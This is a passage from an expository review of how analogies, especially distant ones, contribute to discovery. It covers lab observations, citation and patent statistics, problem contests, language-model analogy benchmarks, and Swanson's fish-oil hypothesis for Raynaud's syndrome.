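The experts in this study started from an everyday event and found a match in their own field, much as Luria did when he watched a slot machine and thought of bacteria. Einstein had to start from his problem and find a branch of mathematics he barely knew, and he needed Grossmann's help. Goldwater's results suggest that deep knowledge of a field helps people see the relevance of something they come across, but they give no evidence that it helps people retrieve a principle from a field they have not studied.

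Expertise may also help people choose better analogies. Gentner and her colleagues describe an experiment by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling a problem that only looked similar, but the experts rejected it more quickly.

A little evidence suggests that broad training helps too. Goldwater and colleagues describe a task in which students sorted descriptions of natural and social phenomena. Students on an intensive programme that covered several sciences grouped them by causal pattern, such as positive feedback, whatever the field, while social science students grouped them by subject. But the task did not test retrieval, because the students had all the descriptions in front of them, and the programme may have attracted people who already thought that way.

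### Molecular biologists at work

In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent about a year following four laboratories run by leading molecular biologists at a large American university, to observe scientific thinking as it happened. He recorded their regular meetings, in which researchers present unfinished work and colleagues question it, and also used interviews and drafts of papers. He then classified every analogy in the transcripts.

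In 16 meetings he counted 99 analogies, of which only two came from outside biology. Nearly all the rest compared the problem with work on the same or another organism. A researcher whose experiment had gone wrong would typically mention a similar experiment that had worked, while someone looking for a hypothesis might ask what a related gene does in another organism. Researchers used the rare distant analogies mainly to explain an idea to other people.

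Other descriptions of Dunbar's work seem to contradict this. Goldwater and colleagues write that distant analogies did occur, especially when scientists were generating hypotheses, and *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting* says that more than half of the analogies had no apparent surface similarity. These writers are probably measuring different things. A gene in yeast and a gene in a virus may have little in common on the surface, so a comparison between them can be distant in Gentner's sense even though both belong to biology. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, report that the scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike the subjects of many memory experiments, and that the type of analogy they used changed with their goals.

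Dunbar also saw two of the laboratories run into the same problem, a protein that stuck to a filter. In one, everyone was an expert on the bacterium *E. coli*, and they spent weeks trying one remedy after another. The other had biochemists, geneticists and medical students, who talked it over and solved it in a single meeting. This is only one incident, but it is a good example of how a mix of backgrounds can help. In this case the backgrounds were spread over several people and were all within the life sciences.

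Molecular biologists may be unusual in drawing their analogies mostly from their own field. Trench (2014), in *Explaining the abundance of distant analogies in naturalistic observations of experts*, notes that psychologists did the same, but that observations of politicians, journalists, teachers, managers and design engineers were more mixed. A politician who wants to persuade voters has good reason to choose a source they already know, whereas a biologist talking to colleagues can assume they know biology.

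### Near and far sources in design

Dunbar counted how often scientists used each kind of analogy, but these counts don't show whether the rare far ones were better. Joel Chan, Christian Schunn and their colleagues have compared the results of drawing on near and far sources in engineering and design, where judges can rate many solutions to the same problem.

In an experiment published in 2011, engineering students designed a device that collects energy from human motion, and some of them saw patents as examples. Patents from distant fields led to more novel ideas than near ones did, but the quality of those ideas varied more. That variation is an advantage if a designer can discard the failures and keep the best idea. But Fu, Chan and colleagues concluded from a later study, which measured distance from the wording of patents, that sources can be so distant that they do harm.

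In 2015, Chan, Steven Dow and Schunn studied real proposals from a website where people suggest designs for social problems and list what inspired them. They used a computer to measure how distant each source was from the problem, and checked which proposals the site's experts shortlisted. Proposals that cited sources were shortlisted more often than those that didn't, but nearer sources were associated with more success than farther ones, and this held across a dozen different problems. The researchers did not assign sources at random, and the experts may have preferred ideas that were easy to recognise as solutions. Even so, the result counts against the popular belief that the best ideas come from distant sources.

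In another study that year, Chan and Schunn analysed the conversations of a professional design team. After a far analogy, the designers produced ideas faster, but each new idea was more similar than usual to the one before it. The analogy seems to have helped them explore one line of thought, rather than leap to another as people might imagine.

### Why the famous stories look different

Maxwell's cells and Darwin's use of Malthus seem to conflict with the finding that only two of 99 analogies were far ones. One possible explanation is that decisive far analogies do occur but are too rare for an observer to catch. If a laboratory produces one in five years of weekly meetings, or about 250 meetings, an observer who attends 16 of them has only about a 6% chance of seeing it. Many such ideas also come to people outside meetings, as one did to Poincaré on an omnibus.

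Memory may also distort the record. Dunbar found that scientists soon forgot most of the analogies they had used in meetings. If people forget the dull comparisons and remember the slot machine, memoirs will make far analogies seem more common than they were. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1995) point out a similar bias among theorists, who pay attention to striking remindings even though many are mundane, as when one bicycle reminds somebody of another.

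The laboratory experiments probably underestimate how readily scientists notice useful analogies. An undergraduate who read a story ten minutes ago and has no interest in tumours is very different from a scientist who has worked on a problem for years. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had left a puzzle unsolved could use a relevant clue they met later without being told it was relevant, which fits Luria's story well. Gick and Holyoak, however, found no such benefit from starting on the problem first. About 35% of their students noticed the connection by themselves, whether they started on the tumour problem before or after reading about the fortress.

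Despite these disagreements, people commonly fail to think of knowledge they have and need. This weakens the argument that a machine could do all of science if it knew enough. The vision scientists knew why balloons float, but this helped them little until somebody prompted them. This failure to recall relevant knowledge also means that distant knowledge could be more useful than human discoveries suggest, since scientists may use near sources mainly because those come to mind.

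Gick and Holyoak suggested that the students given a hint may have succeeded by trying each of the three stories in turn. They added that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything a person knows might supply the analogy. It might be practical for a computer, which can compare a problem with a very large number of stored cases, provided that it could also reject the thousands of comparisons that don't help.

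## Statistical studies of papers, patents and problem contests

Dunbar's 99 analogies came from four laboratories in one science. To find out whether unusual combinations of ideas succeed in science generally, other researchers have used databases that list what each paper cites and how often later papers cite it. These databases cover millions of papers, but a paper's references are only a rough guide to where its ideas came from.

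### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They treated a paper as a set of combinations, much as Weitzman's model treats an invention. A paper with 30 references contains 435 pairs of references, and each of these gives a pair of journals. For every pair of journals, they counted how often that year's papers cited the two together and compared the count with chance. To estimate chance, a computer shuffled the citations at random but kept the number that each paper gave and received, so that popular journals stayed popular. The score for a pair is

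$$z = \frac{\text{actual count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled counts}}$$

If papers cite two journals together 50 times, and the shuffled counts average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 6. A positive score means the pair is conventional, and a negative one means it is rarer than chance would predict. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* but –17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

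Uzzi and colleagues then summarized each paper with two numbers. The median score of its pairs measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th-percentile score shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000.

| Overall conventionality | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
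|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that were mostly conventional but had a few unusual pairs were the most successful, becoming hits at nearly twice the usual rate. Papers that had unusual pairs but were less conventional overall did hardly better than average. Citations peaked among papers more conventional than about 90% of the others, which fits Dunbar's finding that biologists mostly compare their problems with other work in biology.

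However, an unusual pair of journals need not come from distant fields. In the 1990s, only 40% of the journal pairs that crossed a disciplinary boundary were rarer than expected by chance. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which routinely overlaps with chemistry and engineering. The table is therefore good evidence about rare combinations but weaker evidence about distant ones.

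### Does distance help?

Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, measured distance directly, using a map of science that places 554 subdisciplines closer together the more similar their journals' references and keywords are. They studied 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that cited more than one subdiscipline. For each pair of subdisciplines, they compared the citations received by papers citing both with the average for all papers citing one of them. In the resulting citation rate, 1 means that papers citing both received as many citations as expected. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance, four of which appear below.

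| Distance between the subdisciplines | Mean citation rate | Median citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest group | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Fifth group | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Seventh group | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| Farthest group | 1.72 | 1.50 |

The often-quoted figure that papers citing remote areas together receive 72% more citations comes from the farthest group's rate of 1.72. The nearest group was already 26% above expectation, so the farthest pairs did only about 37% better than the nearest. The median also barely rises after the seventh group, and Larivière and colleagues attribute most of the later increase in the mean to a few highly cited pairs. In the most extreme case, papers citing research on both child abuse and leukaemia received 27.5 times as many citations as expected.

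Their counting method also makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of variety. A paper that cites two subdisciplines is counted twice, once for each subdiscipline in the pair, while a paper that cites ten is counted 90 times. Papers that cite many subdisciplines receive more citations anyway, and they are more likely to include a remote pair.

In *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015) studied 62,408 papers from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and a branch of physics. They separately measured how many fields each paper cited, how evenly it divided its references among them, and how far apart the fields were on average. Papers that cited more fields were cited more often themselves, up to a point. Papers were cited less often when the fields were further apart, and also when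 the references were more evenly divided.

Their estimates also show where the best distance lies. If $D$ is the average distance between the fields a paper cites, on a scale from 0 to 1, its contribution to the paper's (logarithmic) citation score is

$$0.183\,D - 0.317\,D^2$$

which is largest when $D = 0.183/(2 \times 0.317) \approx 0.29$. The average paper in the sample had a distance of 0.58, about two standard deviations beyond that point. For most of these papers, then, a little more distance went with slightly fewer citations. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues offer two explanations. Research that joins distant fields may fail more often, or it may be just as good but find fewer readers willing to cite it.

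They covered four fields and one year, while Larivière and colleagues covered nearly everything, so neither result refutes the other. But the smaller study is the better test of distance, because it holds constant the number of fields a paper draws on. Together, the studies make a fairly good case for drawing on several fields, but offer only weak support for choosing the most remote ones.

### Outsiders and surprise

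Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, asked which papers would have surprised a well-informed observer. They analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. For papers, they separated contents, meaning the keywords that describe the subject, from contexts, meaning the journals cited. A model learned from earlier years which keywords, or which journals, tend to occur together, and it scored each possible combination $h$ by

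$$\lambda_h = \sum_d \prod_{i \in h} \theta_{id} \times \prod_{i \in h} r_i$$

Here $\theta_{id}$ is the probability that item $i$ belongs to hidden topic $d$, and $r_i$ is the item's popularity. Suppose there are two topics and two equally popular keywords. If both keywords belong to the first topic with probability 0.9, the sum is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If one belongs to the first topic with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the sum is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so a paper that combines them is more surprising. The model scored a real combination of keywords from the following year higher than a random one at least 95% of the time.

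In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited. Papers that cited the most surprising combinations of journals were four times as likely, and nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways were in that top 10%. The two kinds of surprise were almost independent. For instance, a famous paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases cited a very surprising combination of journals but had a quite ordinary combination of keywords.

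Shi and Evans also studied who produces these papers, comparing scientists with unusual careers, teams with unusual mixtures of members, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish in a field far from their own. Expeditions predicted success best. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, even when the scientists had ordinary careers and the team was not especially mixed. Delbrück, the physicist who worked out the mathematics of Luria's bacteria, made this kind of expedition.

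But expeditions into other fields sometimes fail. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) recounts that Richard Feynman spent a sabbatical in Delbrück's laboratory in 1959–60 and found that his methods for solving physics problems did not help him much there. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that very large changes of direction can reduce a researcher's impact. Shi and Evans had only papers that had passed peer review, so their data would have missed Feynman's year if he had published nothing.

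That filter could produce much of the effect. Suppose that scientists write 100 ordinary papers and 100 surprising ones, with eight future hits in each group. If editors accept 80 of the ordinary papers but only 20 of the surprising ones, including all the hits, then 10% of the published ordinary papers will be hits and 40% of the surprising ones. Readers would conclude that surprise quadruples the chance of success, although both groups had the same 8% hit rate before review. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how sceptically reviewers treat new work.

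Their results for patents and prizes are less favourable to outsiders. Expeditions had no significant link with success among patents. Papers by Nobel prizewinners had surprising keywords but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans think this is because each discipline rewards work that stays within its boundaries. It is also possible that many of the greatest discoveries in medicine really did come from new combinations within a field.

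### What a reference records

All these results measure success by citations, but a paper may be highly cited because it offers a convenient method or a good summary. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues mention a survey in which biomedical scientists associated their own most cited papers more with steady progress and synthesis than with surprise or disruption.

References are an even less reliable record of where ideas came from. Jung and colleagues collected citations between papers on different topics and had a language model check whether the citing paper used, or could have used, the cited paper's idea through an analogy. The model rejected about 91% of the citations, mostly because they only gave background. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, most of the remote pairs that Larivière and colleagues counted did not involve analogy.

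Authors also choose references to suit their readers. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his theory of gravity in traditional geometry, even though his new calculus had been important in developing it. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite far more heavily from journals similar to the one they are publishing in than from distant ones. A paper that draws a great deal on another field may therefore look conventional from its references. Everyday experiences that contributed to a discovery, such as watching a slot machine at a faculty dance, don't appear in reference lists at all.

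### Problems open to anyone

Contests avoid several of these difficulties. In the best-known study, *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) examined 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on the website InnoCentive. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them. Anyone could register, read a problem and submit a solution for a prize, typically about $25,000. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them and found acceptable solutions to 49 of the problems.

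Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Of the 320 people who gave complete answers, 39 had won. After adjusting for who chose to enter, Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that each point further from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

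This design gives more direct evidence about problem solving than citations do. The company had defined the problem and what a solution must achieve before anyone proposed a combination of ideas. A solution won because it met those requirements, whether or not it was fashionable. The records also include people who tried and failed, whom a database of published papers leaves out.

The estimate is weak, however. It rests on 39 winners and was only marginally significant, and the simple correlation between distance and winning was 0.09. Winners were also about twice as likely as losers to answer the survey. People who thought a problem was too far from their own field presumably never entered, so the result applies to outsiders who had some reason to think they could help. The companies' specialists had usually failed already, so the obvious ideas from within the field had probably been tried.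 Outsiders may have much less of an advantage on a new problem.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. In one case, a company could not work out what an abnormality in its toxicology research meant, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field. Scientists with fewer declared interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win.

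So the successful solvers each recognised something familiar in an unfamiliar problem, as Goldwater's geoscientists did with the balloon. They were not polymaths searching through distant fields. Broadcasting a problem makes retrieval easier, because an idea that is remote from the work of the company's scientists may be familiar to somebody who reads the announcement.

### The burden of knowledge

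The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors, has a theory of why such breadth is increasingly found in groups rather than individuals. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005; journal version 2009), he argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, and specialists then have to work in teams. Jones derived six predictions from this theory and found evidence consistent with all of them in data on individual inventors.

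Teams might have grown for other reasons, such as the cost of equipment. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis tested the theory in theoretical mathematics, which needs little equipment. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of its mathematics suddenly became available in the West. In the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, teams then grew more than in other subfields, and researchers became more specialised. This is unusually good evidence that more knowledge causes specialisation, because the timing of the collapse had nothing to do with how Western mathematicians preferred to work.

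The burden does not always grow. A forum post, *against the burden of knowledge*, argues that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. Its example is that once astronomers had put the sun at the centre, they could replace circular orbits with ellipses without mastering the complicated circles of the ancient system. That is true for later students, but Kepler spent years on theories built from circles before he gave them up.

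Teams seem to make up for some of the breadth that their members lack. Uzzi and colleagues found that 36% of papers by a single author contained unusual pairs of journals, compared with 50% of papers by three or more. The larger teams' papers were just as conventional overall, so they gained breadth without losing depth in the main subject. But Shi and Evans found that a mixed team predicted success less well than an expedition did, which suggests that it matters who works on which problem, as well as how much the group knows.

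InnoCentive gives some idea of how hard it is to arrange such meetings. It announced its problems to as many as 80,000 people. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted solutions, but the companies found no acceptable answer to 70% of the problems.

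## Controlled tests of analogy in language models

A language model's training text covers much of what InnoCentive's thousands of readers collectively know. But to be useful in the same way, the model must also connect a problem with something in a different subject. Researchers have tested this since 2022. In the early tests, they supplied both sides of the analogy and so measured mapping, but some recent tests require the model to find a source itself.

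### Scrambled alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the kinds of puzzle that psychologists give students. In one kind, the letters a b c d change to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. In another, the digits in a three-by-three grid follow a rule, and the solver fills in the last cell. GPT-3 beat the average student at the University of California, Los Angeles, on both, although the best student got every grid right.

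Critics suspected GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, rearranged the alphabet so that the familiar order was no help, and the scores of GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 fell. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also gave altered puzzles to people. If b and u swap places in the alphabet, a u c d should change to a u c e. Across all the alphabets they tried, some made of symbols, people solved 75% of the simplest letter puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

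Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids, either by moving the blank cell or by replacing the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original grids | Blank cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was, so it had not misread the grid. It showed a similar weakness on story puzzles. When GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories matched the plot of a third, it was right 16 times out of 18 if the correct story came first, but only 11 times if the correct story came second.

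Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' mistakes on the alphabet puzzles came from trouble with counting. To find the letter two places after h in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to locate h in a list and count along it, and models of that time counted badly. Webb and his colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, without suggesting what to use it for. GPT-4 used the code to look up letters' positions, and then did about as well as people.

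The reply is convincing about the alphabets, because someone who miscounts may still have understood the analogy. But it came out before Lewis and Mitchell published their results on grids and stories, and miscounting doesn't obviously explain why the position of a blank cell or the order of two stories should matter.

Newer models differ widely on puzzles that use the same scrambled alphabet, the kind that started the dispute. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on 1,200 puzzles each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the easier half and 97% of the harder half, in which the solver often has to skip a letter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 91% and 85%, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 only 59% and 30%. People in the 2024 experiment solved 51.5% of the harder puzzles. The 2026 study used only one alphabet, which has been online since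 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data.

Those models are also good at recognising a shared plot. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, showed models one story and 20 candidates, some of which illustrated the same proverb. Others resembled the first story only on the surface. The models scored each candidate, and the researchers ranked the candidates by score. For each true match, they worked out what share of the stories down to that point were matches, then averaged the shares. If the only two matches come first and fourth, the result is

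$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75$$

A perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.82, while two small Llama models averaged about 0.35. These models were given all the candidates, unlike the students who had to recall the story of Karla the hawk after a week.

### Designing products from a random source

Liu and colleagues, who told the story of the burrs and Velcro, tested whether a randomly chosen source makes ideas more original. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a car and a refrigerator. Half the people had to give each product a property taken from an assigned source, such as a cactus, a pickle or a symphony orchestra. The other half received no source and instead thought of something users needed and proposed a way to provide it. The models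 did both tasks.

This produced 2,800 ideas, half from people and half from models. OpenAI's o3 reworded every idea as a short product description to remove differences in style and any mention of the source. About 1,000 recruits then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they were worth investing in. Since o3 was one of the seven models tested, its rewording might have favoured its own ideas, but the models ranked in the same order in a pilot study without rewording.

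A random source raised people's average originality rating from 2.57 to 2.93. With the same sources, o3 averaged 3.83 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76. The weakest model, Llama 3.3, averaged 3.02, which was not reliably better than people. But the random source did not help the models as a group, which did just as well when they started from a user's need.

That average does not show the effect of distance. Liu and colleagues estimated how far apart each product and source were by comparing sentences from their Wikipedia articles. Both people and models had more original ideas when the product and source were farther apart. Pairing sneakers with a sofa led to extra cushioning, whereas pairing a car with an octopus led one person to imagine a car that climbs and floats on eight tentacles, and o3 to propose tiny suction pads for parking on a steep wall. People gained from nearly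 any source, but o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the highest ratings, gained only from the more distant ones.

| Pairings counted | Gain in originality for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Farther half | 0.12 |
| Farthest tenth | 0.24 |

The seven models together did worse with a near source than without one, and did no better than break even with the distant ones.

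Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps only when the thinker would not have reached it anyway. Three of the models learned from 15 to 18 trillion tokens, roughly as much language as 7,000 people encounter in a lifetime, so a source that seems remote to a person may not be remote for these models. This explanation does not fit the results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 well. If they did best because they had learned from the most text, they should have gained the least from a distant source, but they gained the most. Liu and colleagues think these two may be better at using a distant source once they have it.

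People and models also differed in what they took from the same source. In Gentner's terms, people tended to carry over attributes, while models tended to carry over relations. Given a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, and models proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust. Given a cactus, people proposed a backpack with thorns to deter thieves, and models proposed one with fine spines that collect drinking water from the air. The lead researcher scored all 1,400 ideas by hand, so the comparison rests on one person's judgement.

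However, the recruits' ratings support it. When people worked from a random source, the most original tenth of their ideas were as original as the models' best, but 0.81 points less useful. One person used the pickle to propose a green desk that smells of vinegar and leaks juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

The participants may not have tried very hard. To test this, Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person. The models' answers became shorter but still mostly carried over structure. When told to answer like an artist who notices how things look, the models too proposed pickle-green paint. They can evidently carry over either structure or appearance, and in ordinary use they lean towards structure.

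Unlike a scientific hypothesis, an idea for a consumer product such as a backpack can be good without being true. The raters were members of the public judging short descriptions, and the ideas they rated as highly original were mostly ones they considered hard to build. The experiment is good evidence that models can develop sensible product ideas from an odd source, but weak evidence about how often such a source would help a chemist.

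### How widely models range

A computer picked the sources in that experiment, but Yuanhao Shen and colleagues, who used Maxwell as their example of distant borrowing, let the models pick. They gave ten models sentences from collections of short stories and metaphors, and asked each model ten separate times for a sentence analogous to each one. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, then grouped each set of ten answers by subject. The answers fell into only about two groups on average, and Grok 4.5 averaged the most, at 3.5. For a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", one model kept returning to books and quiet rivers.

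Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this tendency to give much the same few answers to an open question, and it also affects models that propose ideas for research problems. Shen and colleagues' design may exaggerate it because each request was separate, so the model could not see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, as a person with ten tries would.

They also tested whether asking for variety helps. The table shows their results for five small models that anyone can download, averaged over the three collections of sentences. GPT-4o-mini rated quality from 1 to 5.

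| Model | Groups, plain request | Groups, variety requested | Quality, plain request | Quality, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.35 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.11 | 3.56 |
| Phi-4 mini | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.32 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.30 | 3.89 |

Asking for variety added about one subject and lowered quality by nearly half a point. Making the choice of words more random lowered quality less but also added fewer subjects. With one such method, Mistral's quality fell only from 4.32 to 4.21, but its answers varied more in wording than in ideas and still covered just 2.3 subjects.

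People who checked a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's groupings agreed with them 95% of the time. Shen and colleagues report no such check on its quality scores. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to familiar comparisons, some of the apparent loss of quality comes from its scoring and not from the analogies.

Using several models may not widen the range of answers much either. The answers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means that two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Some pairs, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, overlapped less.

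Shen and colleagues had no human group. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler experiment to compare people with six models on 846 problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" People had given 26,265 answers, of which 9,136 were different. The models gave 203,040 answers, of which only 5,943 were different, partly because the same six models each answered every problem 40 times, whereas the human answers came from many different people.

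Much of the variety in people's answers was also of little use. Raters scored the answers of five of the six models slightly higher than people's, but this advantage disappeared when only the most common answers were compared. People's best answers were as good as the models', but people also gave many more bad ones, which lowered their scores. Models also found some good answers that no person had given. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", they offered "shock", which raters preferred to the best human answer, "chaos".

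### When the model has to find the source

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) combines the two difficulties, introducing 200 coloured-grid puzzles based on ordinary objects and physical effects. Each shows several grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, teal cells represent ice and red cells represent hot water, but the solver isn't told this. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and together they become the same number of blue cells, which represent cold water.

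Undergraduates solved 58% of the puzzles on the first attempt. With up to twelve attempts, GPT-5.2 solved 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 29% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7%. These models are older than GPT-5.4, and they had to write each answer as a table of numbers, which is an awkward way to represent a picture. Still, these results suggest that success with scrambled alphabets is not enough to conclude that models have mastered analogy.

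Models seem to fail partly because they don't retrieve the right source for the analogy. On the puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro identified the right source every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none. Chen and colleagues then wrote software that makes models suggest many possible sources, turn each into a program and test it on the example grids. Models using the software solved 9 of 17 puzzles, which were chosen mainly because models had done badly on them. The software also let the models correct their mistakes, so the longer list of sources accounts for only part of this result.

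The results of these experiments are fairly consistent if mapping and retrieval are separate abilities in models, as they seem to be in people. Given a cactus and a backpack, a strong model finds a relation worth carrying from one to the other. When it has to choose the source of the analogy itself, it tends to return to a few familiar subjects, even though its training text covered thousands. Its ideas can still look original because raters judge each one separately and don't see that the model would give nearly the same idea again.

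For discovery, the repetition matters more than the quality of any single answer. Suppose the analogy a scientist needs is equally likely to come from any of 100 fields. A model that always draws on the same three has a 3% chance of finding it, however often it is asked. A program could name all 100 fields in turn, but someone would have to reject 99 analogies. That is easy when the result is a desk that leaks pickle juice, but rejecting a plausible idea about a protein may take months in a laboratory.

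## Systems that search for useful links between fields

A useful idea can stay in print for years without reaching the people who need it, because it appeared in journals they don't read. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson of the University of Chicago described a way to look for such ideas. Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, another shows that B plays a part in C, and no paper mentions A and C together. Anyone who reads both groups can propose, without doing an experiment, that A affects C.

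### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and cut off blood flow. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he manually compared the titles of papers about the syndrome with those of papers about fish oil.

| Linking term (B) | Papers on Raynaud's syndrome (C) | Papers on fish oil (A) |
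|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | Patients tend to have thick blood | A fatty acid in fish oil makes blood thinner |
| Platelet aggregation | Patients' platelets, which help blood to clot, tend to clump | The same fatty acid reduces clumping |

Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients. This was only a hypothesis, since thick blood might be an effect of the syndrome and not a cause, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to help.

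Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah tested the idea on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which, and the researchers timed how long they could stand cold before blood stopped flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients whose syndrome was not caused by another disease. In five of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. With so few patients, this difference could be due to chance. If the same six patients would have improved on either oil, chance alone would put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time.

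Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. But *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) later covered three trials of essential fatty acids, the family that includes the fats in fish oil, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied. It also judged most trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's poor. A more recent review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites DiGiacomo's work as promising. Swanson's hypothesis was worth testing, but the trials have not settled whether it is right.

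Swanson may not have been the first to connect fish oil with Raynaud's. In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) raise the possibility that he drew attention to a connection someone had already made.

A computer can match terms in two sets of titles without curiosity or a plan. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) later recovered the fish-oil hypothesis with a partly automatic method in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*. So a simple procedure with no goals of its own can produce a hypothesis worth a clinical trial, if someone gives it the right topics.

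### Too many links

The task becomes much harder when the program has only the name of the disease. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a test in which a program ranked everything it could connect to Raynaud's through shared terms. Fish oil came 1,025th. On the list for migraine, magnesium, which Swanson had suggested, came 166th. A more elaborate statistical measure ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. A doctor who spent a day on each candidate would take almost three years to reach fish oil, although a program could shorten the list by removing links that were already known.

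Swanson later wrote down rules for ranking candidates, one of which favours substances with many linking terms. Kostoff and colleagues called the rules arbitrary. They imagined that the best treatment for Raynaud's was three vitamins, one to thin the blood, one to stop platelets clumping and one to keep the vessels open. Each vitamin would rank low because it has only one link to the disease. They concluded that for two decades most systems of this kind had discovered nothing, although they thought newer methods could do much better. They also pointed out that nobody knows how many undiscovered links exist, so nobody can say what share a system has found.

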